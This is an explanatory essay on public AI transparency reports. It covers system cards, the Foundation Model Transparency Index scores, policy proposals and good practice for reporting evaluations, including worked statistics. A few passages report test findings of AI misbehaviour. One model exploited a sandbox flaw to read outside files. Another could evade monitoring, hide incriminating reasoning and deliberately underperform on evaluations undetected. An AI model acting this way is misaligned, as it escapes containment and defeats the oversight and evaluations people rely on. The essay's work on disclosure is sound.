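# Public AI transparency reports: what they should contain and what they should withhold

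## What a public AI transparency report is and who asks for one

An AI transparency report is a public document in which a developer describes an AI model, the tests it ran, the risks it found and sometimes the training data. Developers usually publish it as a model card or system card when they release the model. Governments, academics and nonprofit groups have pressed developers for such reports since 2023. Developers find it harder to decide whether to include details that could also do harm if published, such as test questions, weaknesses in a model's protections or the exact sources of its training data.

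Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a typical recent example. About 30 of its roughly 210 pages cover catastrophic risks, such as whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Other chapters cover hacking ability, harmful requests, the model's conduct when it works as an agent with tools, alignment (whether the model does what its developer and users intend), the model's possible welfare, and everyday capabilities such as coding and mathematics. Some of the findings are unflattering to the company. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", and discloses that during outside testing the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and read files outside it.

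Anthropic covers the training data in a single paragraph. It lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It also says that it removed duplicates and filtered the material, and explains how its web crawler treats site owners' instructions. It gives no quantities and names no dataset. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly gives training data little space. Its section on data and training starts on page 6 and ends by page 7, while the chapter on monitorability (how well overseers can follow what a model is doing) takes up more than 25 pages.

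An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its protections work. For example, the Anthropic card includes a set of multiple-choice virology questions with images, on which the model scored 0.58 and human experts averaged 0.221. A safeguard is a protection against misuse, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or monitoring accounts. Training data are the text, images and other material a developer uses to build a model.

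A model card describes a model, and a system card also covers the safeguards around it. The difference matters for Fable and Mythos, which have the same weights (the numbers that training produces). Fable has strict safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic therefore has to state in each chapter of the system card which of the two it tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the successor model.

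### Where the form came from

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes two frameworks as pioneering AI documentation: the datasheets that Timnit Gebru and colleagues devised for datasets, and the model cards that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. Both are lists of questions for the developer to answer. The questions in a datasheet include why the dataset was created, who created it and on whose behalf, and who paid for it. The intended readers were mostly AI researchers, and the questions were open-ended, so organizations have answered them very unevenly. Meta's model card for Llama 2 had most of the headings from the 2019 proposal but left several of the detailed questions unanswered.

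The name "transparency report" comes from the internet industry. In 2010 Google published figures on more than 1,200 government requests from 36 jurisdictions to remove content or hand over information. Six companies issued such reports in 2012. After Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about surveillance, the number rose to more than 60 by 2015 and 88 by 2021. New voluntary reporting by the major platforms then declined steeply, and X stopped updating its transparency page.

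The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish transparency reports and prescribes some of their contents. X's first report under that law listed more than 2,000 content moderators whose primary language was English, but at most two for each of several other languages, including Dutch and Polish. A company choosing its own statistics would have had little reason to publish those figures.

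### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) was the turning point for AI developers. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer (the standard design for language models), trained on publicly available and licensed data and then tuned with human feedback. It gave no further details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, and briefly cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons.

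OpenAI did not say which reason, competition or safety, applied to each item it withheld, but the competitive reason fits the list better. A rival laboratory could use nearly everything on it, while it is harder to see how a malicious user without a data center could use the figure for GPT-4's training compute. The safety reason is most plausible if the worry is that someone else will build an equally dangerous model. In that case, both reasons justify withholding the same facts from the same readers, so an outsider cannot tell which one motivated OpenAI.

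OpenAI was fairly forthcoming elsewhere in the document. It reported results for each exam and attached a system card on risks ranging from bias to weapons proliferation. It also disclosed that GPT-4's training data contained parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of test tasks. Because of this overlap, known as contamination, OpenAI left the benchmark out of its results. It promised further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against "the scientific value of further transparency". That promise is an early case of tiered disclosure, in which trusted bodies see more than the public does.

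Later cards also cover tests and risks at length and data only briefly. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) covered the training summary of Anthropic's newest card in one line, finding no meaningful difference from earlier versions.

### The 2024 proposal

Four months after the GPT-4 report, seven companies, including OpenAI, agreed to voluntary White House commitments. One was to publish transparency reports on new models more powerful than the existing frontier, covering safety evaluations, limitations, societal effects and the results of adversarial testing. The pledge covered dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", which in practice let each company decide what to withhold about them. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and the G7 countries adopted a code of conduct with similar provisions in October.

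Bommasani and colleagues thought such requests too vague, and in February 2024 they proposed a fixed format. They called it the Foundation Model Transparency Report, a foundation model being a general-purpose model on which others build applications. Developers would publish one periodically. The design follows six principles, three of which come from what the better social media reports already did:

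- **Centralization:** the company puts the information in one predictable place.
- **Structure:** the report answers specific queries under set headings.
- **Contextualization:** the company explains what a reader needs in order to interpret the information.

The remaining principles respond to failures of those reports:

- **Independent specification:** somebody other than the company decides what goes in.
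- **Standardization:** every company reports the same items in the same form.
- **Methodology:** the company explains how it arrived at each number.

The paper illustrates the last of these with a comparison Google published between its Gemini model and GPT-4 on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions. Google gave Gemini 32 worked examples and had it reason step by step, while GPT-4's score came from five examples without step-by-step reasoning. Readers who see the two scores without that information may draw a conclusion that the scores don't support.

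The paper bases the report's contents on the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of developers' openness. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model (data, labor and computing power), its properties and evaluations, and its use and effects after release. The paper also compares the indicators with six government policies as they stood in early 2024. The EU's AI Act matched 30 indicators, the most of the six. A US executive order, since rescinded, matched five and required disclosure only to the government. Three of the policies covered none of the indicators on data, labor or computing power, and 57 of the 100 indicators appeared in none of the six policies.

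If a developer declines to fill in a field, the authors suggest that it keep the field in the report and, where possible, explain why it is blank. They cite GPT-4 as a case where the developer made clear what it withheld. This is a small request, but it is useful because a marked blank lets readers see that a fact is missing and argue about the reason.

The proposal sets aside the cost of reporting. It also gives little help with facts that an attacker could use, because the reasons it lists for leaving a field blank are expense, legal liability and competition, and safety comes up only in the GPT-4 example. It also called for more than developers were disclosing at the time. The sample report had to combine disclosures from nine developers, and for 18 indicators the authors found no major developer that disclosed anything.

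### What the recent proposals ask for

In September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill known as SB 1047, California's governor Gavin Newsom asked three senior academics and policy experts for advice on governing the most capable models. The result was Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Its authors endorse no particular bill. They name five areas in which the public knows too little:

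- how developers acquire their data
- what they do about safety
- how they protect model weights from theft
- how they and outsiders test models before release
- where people end up using the models

They want unusually specific facts about outside testing, such as how long the testers had access, who paid them and what they were allowed to disclose.

The California report leans toward full publication, arguing that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice harm. It would reserve some details for a government agency or a certified auditor. Its chapter on transparency sets no timetable for developers, but it suggests that companies hosting models periodically provide figures on downloads and use.

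They also answer the objection that openness must compromise security or trade secrets. They argue that the industry is so immature that companies can publish much more before facing any real trade-off. They present this as a strong belief and support it with rules of thumb. Developers can describe risks publicly in general terms, but should give advance notice of a specific vulnerability to those who can fix it. They can publish facts that competitors already know with little harm, and share sensitive commercial facts with a government that keeps them secure. The rule about competitors is sensible but hard to apply, since an outsider rarely knows what rival laboratories know about each other. California has since enacted SB 53, which requires safety reporting from developers of the largest models.

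Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft the nonprofit coalition published in July, focuses on the company rather than the model. The main readers are investors, followed by civil society groups, governments and academics. The draft follows the four-part structure of existing financial and sustainability standards: governance, strategy, management of risks and impacts, and metrics. Partnership on AI suggests that a company disclose, for instance, which board members oversee AI, what share of revenue comes from high-risk uses and how contracts divide liability among suppliers and customers. Companies would include these facts in the reports they already issue, so they would need no new document or timetable.

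Partnership on AI tells companies to leave out immaterial information, even where a reporting standard lists it, because long disclosures bury what matters. Information is material if omitting or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main readers. The concern about length may be reasonable, since system cards can run to 210 pages. But a materiality test lets the company decide much of what to include, and the 2024 proposal was meant to take that decision away from it. Compared with a fixed list, the test produces shorter reports with less padding, but the reports are harder to compare and their omissions are harder to detect.

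### Reports with each release and reports on a schedule

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue for regular, predictable reporting so that readers have the information when they need to make a decision and can follow a company from year to year. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope counts it among his clients, so this is advocacy from people close to the July draft.) System cards instead come out with product launches, which are now frequent. OpenAI published four documents in under eleven weeks: the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on October 26 and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. An annual report alone would leave customers using several generations of models with no public account of any of them.

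Reports published quickly can contain errors. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 in June and two days later corrected several figures that carried the wrong model's name. Scores are also harder to compare over time when a developer revises a test between releases. Anthropic updated its virology evaluation before the September card. Claude Opus 5 had outscored Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version, but Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55 on the new one. Anthropic disclosed the change and considers the differences too small to matter, which is probably right, but a reader who took one score from each card would not know that the models' order depends on the version of the test.

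Anthropic publishes both kinds of document. A system card accompanies each release and covers what is new. A separate risk report, published regularly but not with every model, assesses all the company's models together and examines its protections in depth. The August 2026 risk report describes the situation as of July 15. This division is reasonable, but it means that the September system card's chapter on catastrophic risk mostly lists changes to the risk report.

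Some facts can only come from later reporting, because on launch day nobody knows how often users will break the rules, how many violations the developer will catch or which industries will adopt the model. The 2024 proposal included all three among the subjects that reports should cover. A launch-day card can describe the safeguards and their test results, but a scheduled report has to record how well they worked after launch.

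### Who reads these reports

Partnership on AI's draft includes a table that matches eight kinds of report to six audiences. In the table, regulators, business customers and developers, insurers, and safety researchers are the primary readers of model and system cards, while investors and civil society groups make some use of them. (The table uses "transparency report" only for the older kind, about user data and content rules.) One document can hardly suit all of these readers. As Allison-Hope and Wallace point out, a benchmark score that helps a researcher or a customer is unlikely to mean much to an investor. OpenAI partly addresses this with a summary, the *Safety Overview*, which gives the main findings on GPT-6 Astra and refers readers to the full card.

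The table lists only audiences a developer would welcome, but rivals and attackers also download the report. The table has no separate column for ordinary users or for rights holders, meaning authors, publishers and others who own works that may be in the training data.

Suppose that a developer names a website or archive that supplied a large part of its training data. Bommasani and colleagues observe in the California report that the way a developer obtains data bears on competition, safety, security and copyright all at once. That one name would be worth something different to each reader:

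| Reader | What the name of a data source offers |
|---|---|
| Users | A clue to whether their own posts are in the training data |
| Business customers | A way to judge the legal risk of building on the model |
| Researchers | A place to look for bias, illegal material or leaked test questions |
| Rights holders | Grounds for requesting a license or bringing a lawsuit |
| Regulators | A fact to check against the developer's legal duties |
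| Rivals | A tip about which data are worth collecting or buying |
| Attackers | A hint about where planted material might reach a future model |

Anyone can read a public report, so a useful way to judge a detail is by how much it would add to what each of these readers can already find out. Anthropic's card states that website operators can easily identify visits by its crawler, so these operators would learn nothing from a sentence confirming that the crawler exists. They would learn a great deal from confirmation that their pages survived filtering and were used in training. A novelist whose book is on somebody else's website has no visitor logs to check, and gains more from the name of the source. Rivals crawl the same public web, so they would learn little from a list of famous sites, but they might learn a lot from the terms of an exclusive license. An attacker can already guess that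 the largest public sites are in almost every model's data, and would learn more from the name of a small site that anyone can edit.

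## How much developers disclose today

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose original 100 indicators supplied the contents of the 2024 proposal, is also the most systematic record of what developers publish. Academics at Stanford and several other universities have compiled it three times since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 recorded in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

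### How the Index works

The 2025 edition has 34 "upstream" indicators on the resources used to build a model, 30 "model" indicators on the model itself and its release, and 36 "downstream" indicators on its use. A company earns either one point or zero on each indicator.

To earn the point for licensed data, for example, a company has to name the five largest sources, by volume, of the data it licensed for the model. Only IBM did so, although the press has reported many licensing deals. To earn the point for reproducible capability tests, a company has to publish its code and prompts so that outsiders can rerun the tests. IBM and AI21 Labs did so. A company earns another point by disclosing which abilities it specifically optimized in post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training. Under the old rules, a company could earn a similar point with a description as broad as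 "text generation", which the researchers came to regard as useless. Seven companies met the new standard.

A company can earn a point without disclosing the requested information if it explains that it doesn't have it and names the party that does. Explaining that a contract forbids disclosure usually also earns the point. IBM and Writer, which sell models to other businesses, said they lacked data on how their customers' products use those models. The rule is fair to the companies, but it means that some points are awarded for information the public doesn't get.

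In spring 2025 the team asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team compiled reports on six others from company websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

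Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. They then sent every company its draft scores and invited a response. Companies clarified or added to about 19 disclosures each, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points. The team publishes the finished reports, so some of the information the Index scores becomes public through the Index itself.

### What the companies disclosed

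The table gives each company's total score, followed by the share of indicators it satisfied in four groups. Data acquisition covers where the data came from, and data properties covers facts such as its size and mix of languages.

| Company | Total | Data acquisition | Data properties | Compute | Risks | Who drafted the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Company |
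| Writer | 72 | 58% | 40% | 100% | 40% | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 92% | 0% | 22% | 60% | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 60% | Index team |
| Google | 41 | 33% | 0% | 11% | 20% | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | 17% | 0% | 11% | 40% | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 60% | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 20% | 44% | 20% | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | 33% | 20% | 22% | 20% | Company |
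| Alibaba | 26 | 17% | 20% | 11% | 0% | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% | Index team |
| Average | 41 | 31% | 15% | 26% | 32% | |

Developers disclose least about their data. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on data properties, so they did not disclose even the size of their training set. Nine companies named their compute provider, which is easy for most of them, but only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute the final training run used. According to Wan and colleagues, the developers whose models probably used the most compute are the most secretive about it.

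Test results are easier to find, especially those on capability. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, while four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model. The researchers think this is because capability scores help sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits. Outsiders can rerun few of the tests, and only IBM published enough for them to reproduce its risk evaluations. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well their safeguards worked, but none published what outsiders would need to check those figures. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

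Five companies in the table belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers want to avoid a humiliating rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. That seems plausible, but companies with similar totals can disclose different things. Anthropic and OpenAI satisfied 60% of the risk indicators, while Google and Meta satisfied 20%. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, the most of any pair among the five. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

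Companies now often acknowledge what they are withholding. Amazon did so for 33 indicators and Google for 30. Anthropic gave the same stock reason for 27 indicators, "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". The 2024 proposal called for companies to acknowledge omissions in this way, but a stock reason gives readers little to dispute.

Google gave a more specific reason, saying that a training compute figure, combined with a model's size, architecture and a summary of its data, could help rivals and attackers work out its methods. But Google earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, so it had not disclosed most of those other details anyway. Its argument supports withholding the full set of facts more than it supports withholding the compute figure alone.

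In 2025, companies disclosed more about how they protect model weights from theft. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their weights had published nothing about how they did it. In the 2025 Index, eight of 13 companies described their measures, some for the first time. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which both cited security as a reason for withholding other items. Wan and colleagues believe that a description at the level they require reduces security little, if at all.

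### How much of the fall is real

The average fell 17 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions, but the two averages are not directly comparable because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team wrote 55 new indicators and adapted the other 36 from old ones, making several of them stricter.

The set of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the Index in 2025 with an average score of 21.5, which pulled the overall average down. Based on the published score changes, the nine companies in both editions fell by an average of five or six points, about a third of the overall drop. Their results varied widely. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The other four each lost less than 10.

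A further complication is that all nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Overall, 30% of the companies Stanford CRFM contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the center's summary of the results. The companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, against 25 for the rest. Wan and colleagues think the main reason is that a company writing its own report can include facts it has never published. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point.

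Some of that gap probably reflects attitude, since a secretive company is also less likely to volunteer a report. The researchers checked this with six indicators based on publicly visible facts, such as whether the model's weights are public. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. Anthropic didn't draft its own report but still outscored four of the seven companies that did, although its staff dealt extensively with the researchers once the draft scores were out.

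The best evidence that developers have become more secretive is specific changes at individual companies. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs had put its training data at 1.2 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) but then stopped giving a size. Meta had disclosed the type and number of its training chips, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type and the total hours of use. It also published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Mistral's case is different because its 2024 flagship had open weights, meaning that anyone could download them, and its 2025 flagship did not. The evidence points to a modest decline in openness among established developers and a steep one at Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, rather than a 17-point decline across the whole industry in a year.

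The scores are also becoming outdated. Wan and colleagues assessed the flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which developers have since replaced several times. The 2025 edition still appears to be the latest, and their 2026 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* presents that same edition. Wan and colleagues expected developers to be more open about training data in a later edition, because the EU now requires a public summary of it.

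Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is a narrower review of how well 13 developers document the effects of their models after release. It draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, and covers subjects including usage figures and incident reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Partnership on AI found uneven progress and warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly direct information to private recipients. An index of public documents would miss those disclosures.

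### What IBM's score shows about the cost of openness

IBM satisfied all 34 upstream indicators, so a company can answer every question about data and compute and stay in business. It also estimated that Granite 3 8B cost $10 million, of which the final pre-training run accounted for only $2 million. Writer scored 72 without releasing its model's weights, which suggests that a developer can be fairly transparent without giving its product away.

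It is harder to say how much giving the same answers would hurt OpenAI or Google. IBM sells to businesses, which take on some of the risk of any model they build on and so want to know what went into it. Disclosure is partly marketing for IBM, which advertises the contrast between its models and ones trained on pirated data. Consumers are less able to use such information when they choose a chatbot, and a developer facing copyright suits has a reason not to list its sources. A $10 million model also probably involves fewer secrets that rivals want than a frontier model does. But business customers don't fully explain IBM's openness, since Wan and colleagues also class Amazon as enterprise-focused, and it scored 39.

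A company can also get a perfect score in one group of indicators with brief answers, because the Index gives a point for answering a question, whether the answer is short or thorough. IBM's entry on risk evaluation, as the researchers reproduce it, consists of seven scores between 0.81 and 0.87 on a single test framework, one each for harms such as deception and violence. The scores are for Granite 3.0, although the flagship model being assessed was Granite 3.3. Stanford's center has partnerships with IBM and Google, which the researchers disclose and say did not affect the scoring.

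Comparing the consumer developers gives a better idea of what they could safely publish. Anthropic has released studies of how people use Claude, and satisfied 60% of the indicators on usage data. OpenAI satisfied 20% and Google none. If competition made such figures too dangerous to publish, Anthropic would presumably have withheld them. It is also hard to see what OpenAI gains by no longer naming a cloud provider it had already named. These examples don't show whether the companies could safely list their data sources, because none of the large consumer developers has tried it.

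Developers that release a model's weights may still withhold other information about it. The five open-weight developers in the Index scored higher on average than the eight others, but three of them, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, finished in the bottom half. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

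### The system cards of late 2026

The newest cards are long. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card is 28,000 words, according to *Model Cards*, Free Systems' online collection of 28 cards from nine laboratories. Anthropic's September card is roughly 210 pages. Its June card was 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Length is a poor guide to how much a reader learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that many items have to be in a card in case something goes wrong but look exactly as one would expect, so he skips them. Layouts also change from one card to the next. OpenAI's assessment of dangerous capabilities was chapter 10 of the GPT-6 Astra card in September, beginning on page 71, and chapter 2 of the GPT-6.2 card in November. The new order is probably better for readers, but it makes the two cards harder to compare.

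The cards' descriptions of data sources have hardly changed. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) lists information publicly available on the internet, information from third-party partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI repeated the list almost word for word for GPT-5.6 in mid-2026. The list gives only kinds of source, whereas the Index requires the five largest sources of each kind. Anthropic's paragraph is similarly broad, though Anthropic also describes its web crawler, which the Index covers under a separate indicator. The cards also omit model size. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site about Anthropic's June release, lists parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

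OpenAI publishes more about its training data in a separate document for the EU, the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which is dated the day before the system card. Anyone who judged the company by the card alone would underestimate how much it discloses.

Both developers name outside testers. The GPT-6 Astra card has sections on alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behavior in AI. The institute also tested monitorability. Judging by OpenAI's table of contents, these sections fill about four pages in all, and Apollo's is entirely on page 43. According to Mowshowitz's list of its contents, Anthropic's November card devotes a section to a report by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, on the model's capabilities. Naming the testers is enough to earn a point in the Index, but readers can't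 use the outside tests to compare the two companies' models when those tests cover different subjects.

The cards are strongest on the developers' own evaluations, including some with unwelcome results. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Under the Index, such a finding would earn no more credit than a single favorable score.

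OpenAI has also made the purpose of its tests clearer. In the GPT-6.2 card, it separates the biological tests it uses to decide whether a model has reached its "High" risk level from those for the "Critical" level, and lists tests that are only informative under their own heading. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced single scores with curves that show how results change as the model applies more effort to a problem. It also warned that its figures for older models come from recent versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures in earlier cards. Figures from the same card therefore give a better measure of progress between two models.

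## What readers need to know to judge an evaluation result

A system card can contain hundreds of scores, and readers need to know how the developer obtained a score before they can interpret it. Several organizations have recently listed the facts that evaluators should report. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Best Practice*, published in July 2026, builds on that draft. It comes from NAAIMES, an international network for AI evaluation whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Canada's advice for the network, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, applies more broadly, to all kinds of evaluation. It comes from ISED, the federal department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

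*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) goes into the most detail, with 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a developer could meet all of them with a badly designed test, provided that the report gave readers enough information to see that it was bad.

### Purpose and task

Evaluators should first state why they ran a test and what situation the result applies to. ISED distinguishes between asking for something once and asking for it in hundreds of different ways. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 200 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A reader who doesn't know which situation the result applies to could mistake protection against casual misuse for protection against determined misuse.

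For dangerous capabilities, readers also need to know what conclusions a score can support. A low score on an easy test is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a high score on the same test is only weak evidence that the model has it. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. A developer that didn't choose them beforehand can decide what counts as alarming after seeing the result.

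Readers also need to know what quality the test measures, which evaluators call the construct. NAAIMES gives the example of a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. If a report omits the construct, readers have to infer it from the test's name, which can mislead them. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025 and found a case of this. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included 33 private "Bioweapons knowledge questions", but readers could not tell whether these required recalling facts or planning. One sample question, with the sensitive words removed, would have largely settled that.

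Readers also need to know the task format, because the same questions can be easy in one format and hard in another. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave results from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of image questions that Anthropic also uses. The model had to pick one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. After the report came out, the test's maker, SecureBio, recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. OpenAI could hardly have mentioned SecureBio's later recommendation, but it could have warned that the easier format might hide a difference.

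### The model and the effort behind the score

Developers test several versions of a model before release, including some without the usual safeguards. If the report doesn't identify the version tested, a reader can't tell whether the model is unable to do something or refuses to. McCaslin and colleagues ask for results both with and without safeguards. The version with safeguards sometimes scores higher, as it did on two biological and chemical tests in an OpenAI report.

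Settings can also change the result. Anthropic found that the safety instructions it gives Claude on its own website improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A business that builds on the model without those instructions should not expect the same behavior, but it couldn't tell this from a score reported without the settings.

Reports should also state what tools the model had, how many attempts it made and how much computation it could use. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to perform at its best. Too little elicitation can make a dangerous model seem harmless, while reporting only the best of several attempts can make an unreliable product seem dependable. Treating every model the same way isn't always best, because a prompt that works well for one may work badly for another. NAAIMES advises evaluators to always grade answers the same way, but to vary the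 prompts when they want to find out the most each model can do.

### Grading and human comparisons

A multiple-choice test can be graded with an answer key, but longer answers need a human grader or another AI model. McCaslin and colleagues cite research showing that automated graders can recognize answers from models in their own family and score them more favorably. A developer that grades its new model with one of its older ones could therefore inflate the score without meaning to. NAAIMES and STREAM both call for comparing automated grades with human grades.

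Answer keys can be wrong too. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a customer service test with grading errors that made AI agents look overconfident, because the agents lost credit for answers they were right to be confident in. On tasks with verified grading alone, almost all the agents scored better at predicting their own success.

Human scores help readers understand what a model's score means. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests. This comparison showed progress but not how worrying the model's abilities were. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

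Even that comparison favors the model, because Reed and colleagues note in a caption that the experts took the harder version of the virology test and Gemini took the easier one. Readers also need to know how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how long they worked and whether they had an incentive to try hard. Tired or unmotivated experts produce a low human score, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

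### How certain a score of 83 is

ISED proposes that almost all evaluations include a confidence interval, a range that allows for the luck of which questions were on the test. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95% interval is 74% to 89%. ISED gives no formula, but the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, produces the same figures:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

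Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.83 and n = 100, the calculation is:

- p + z²/2n = 0.83 + 0.0192 = 0.8492
- z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) = 1.96 × √(0.001411 + 0.000096) = 0.0761
- 1 + z²/n = 1.0384
- lower end: (0.8492 − 0.0761) ÷ 1.0384 = 0.745
- upper end: (0.8492 + 0.0761) ÷ 1.0384 = 0.891

The more familiar method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 76% to 90%. The two methods differ most when scores are near 0% or 100%. For a model that scores 100 out of 100, the familiar method gives a range of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 96% to 100%.

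The interval estimates the model's underlying success rate. ISED describes it, slightly imprecisely, as the range of scores to expect from a repeat with similar questions, but the score on a second set of 100 questions would also vary by chance. The calculation assumes that the questions are a fair sample of the subject, and it doesn't account for a badly worded prompt or for questions that the model saw in training.

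Developers can make an interval look too narrow by counting repeated answers as new questions. If a model takes the same 100-question test ten times and gets 830 of 1,000 answers right, the formula with n = 1,000 gives 81% to 85%. But repeating the test adds little information about how the model would do on other questions. STREAM therefore asks for the number of runs as well as the number of questions. For more complicated cases, NIST has tested statistical methods that can account for differences in difficulty between questions. Using data from 22 frontier models, NIST found that these methods often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

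Suppose a rival model scores 87 on the same test, with an interval of 79% to 92%. The two ranges overlap heavily, and ISED says there might be no statistical reason to believe that one model is better. But overlap is only a rough guide, because two models can differ by a statistically significant amount even when their ranges overlap. Since both models answered the same questions, the proper test is a paired comparison. It leaves out the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, and compares how many of the rest each model got right.

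At one extreme, the rival correctly answers the same 83 questions as the first model, plus four more. If the models were equally good, the chance that all four would favor the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. At the other extreme, the models never miss the same question, so only the rival is right on 17 questions and only the first model is right on 13. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 58% of the time. Both probabilities are above the usual 5% threshold, so a four-question lead on this test is too small to show that the rival is better, however much the models' correct answers overlap.

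Suppose one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 90. The second model's confidence interval, 83% to 94%, overlaps with the first's. Depending on which questions each model got right, the p-value could be anywhere from 1.6%, which is strong evidence of a difference, to 25%, which is weak. Readers can't tell which applies without question-by-question results, and summary reports usually omit them. Princeton University researchers say the NIST draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing these results. A developer could do so even for a secret test by numbering the questions and listing which ones each model got right.

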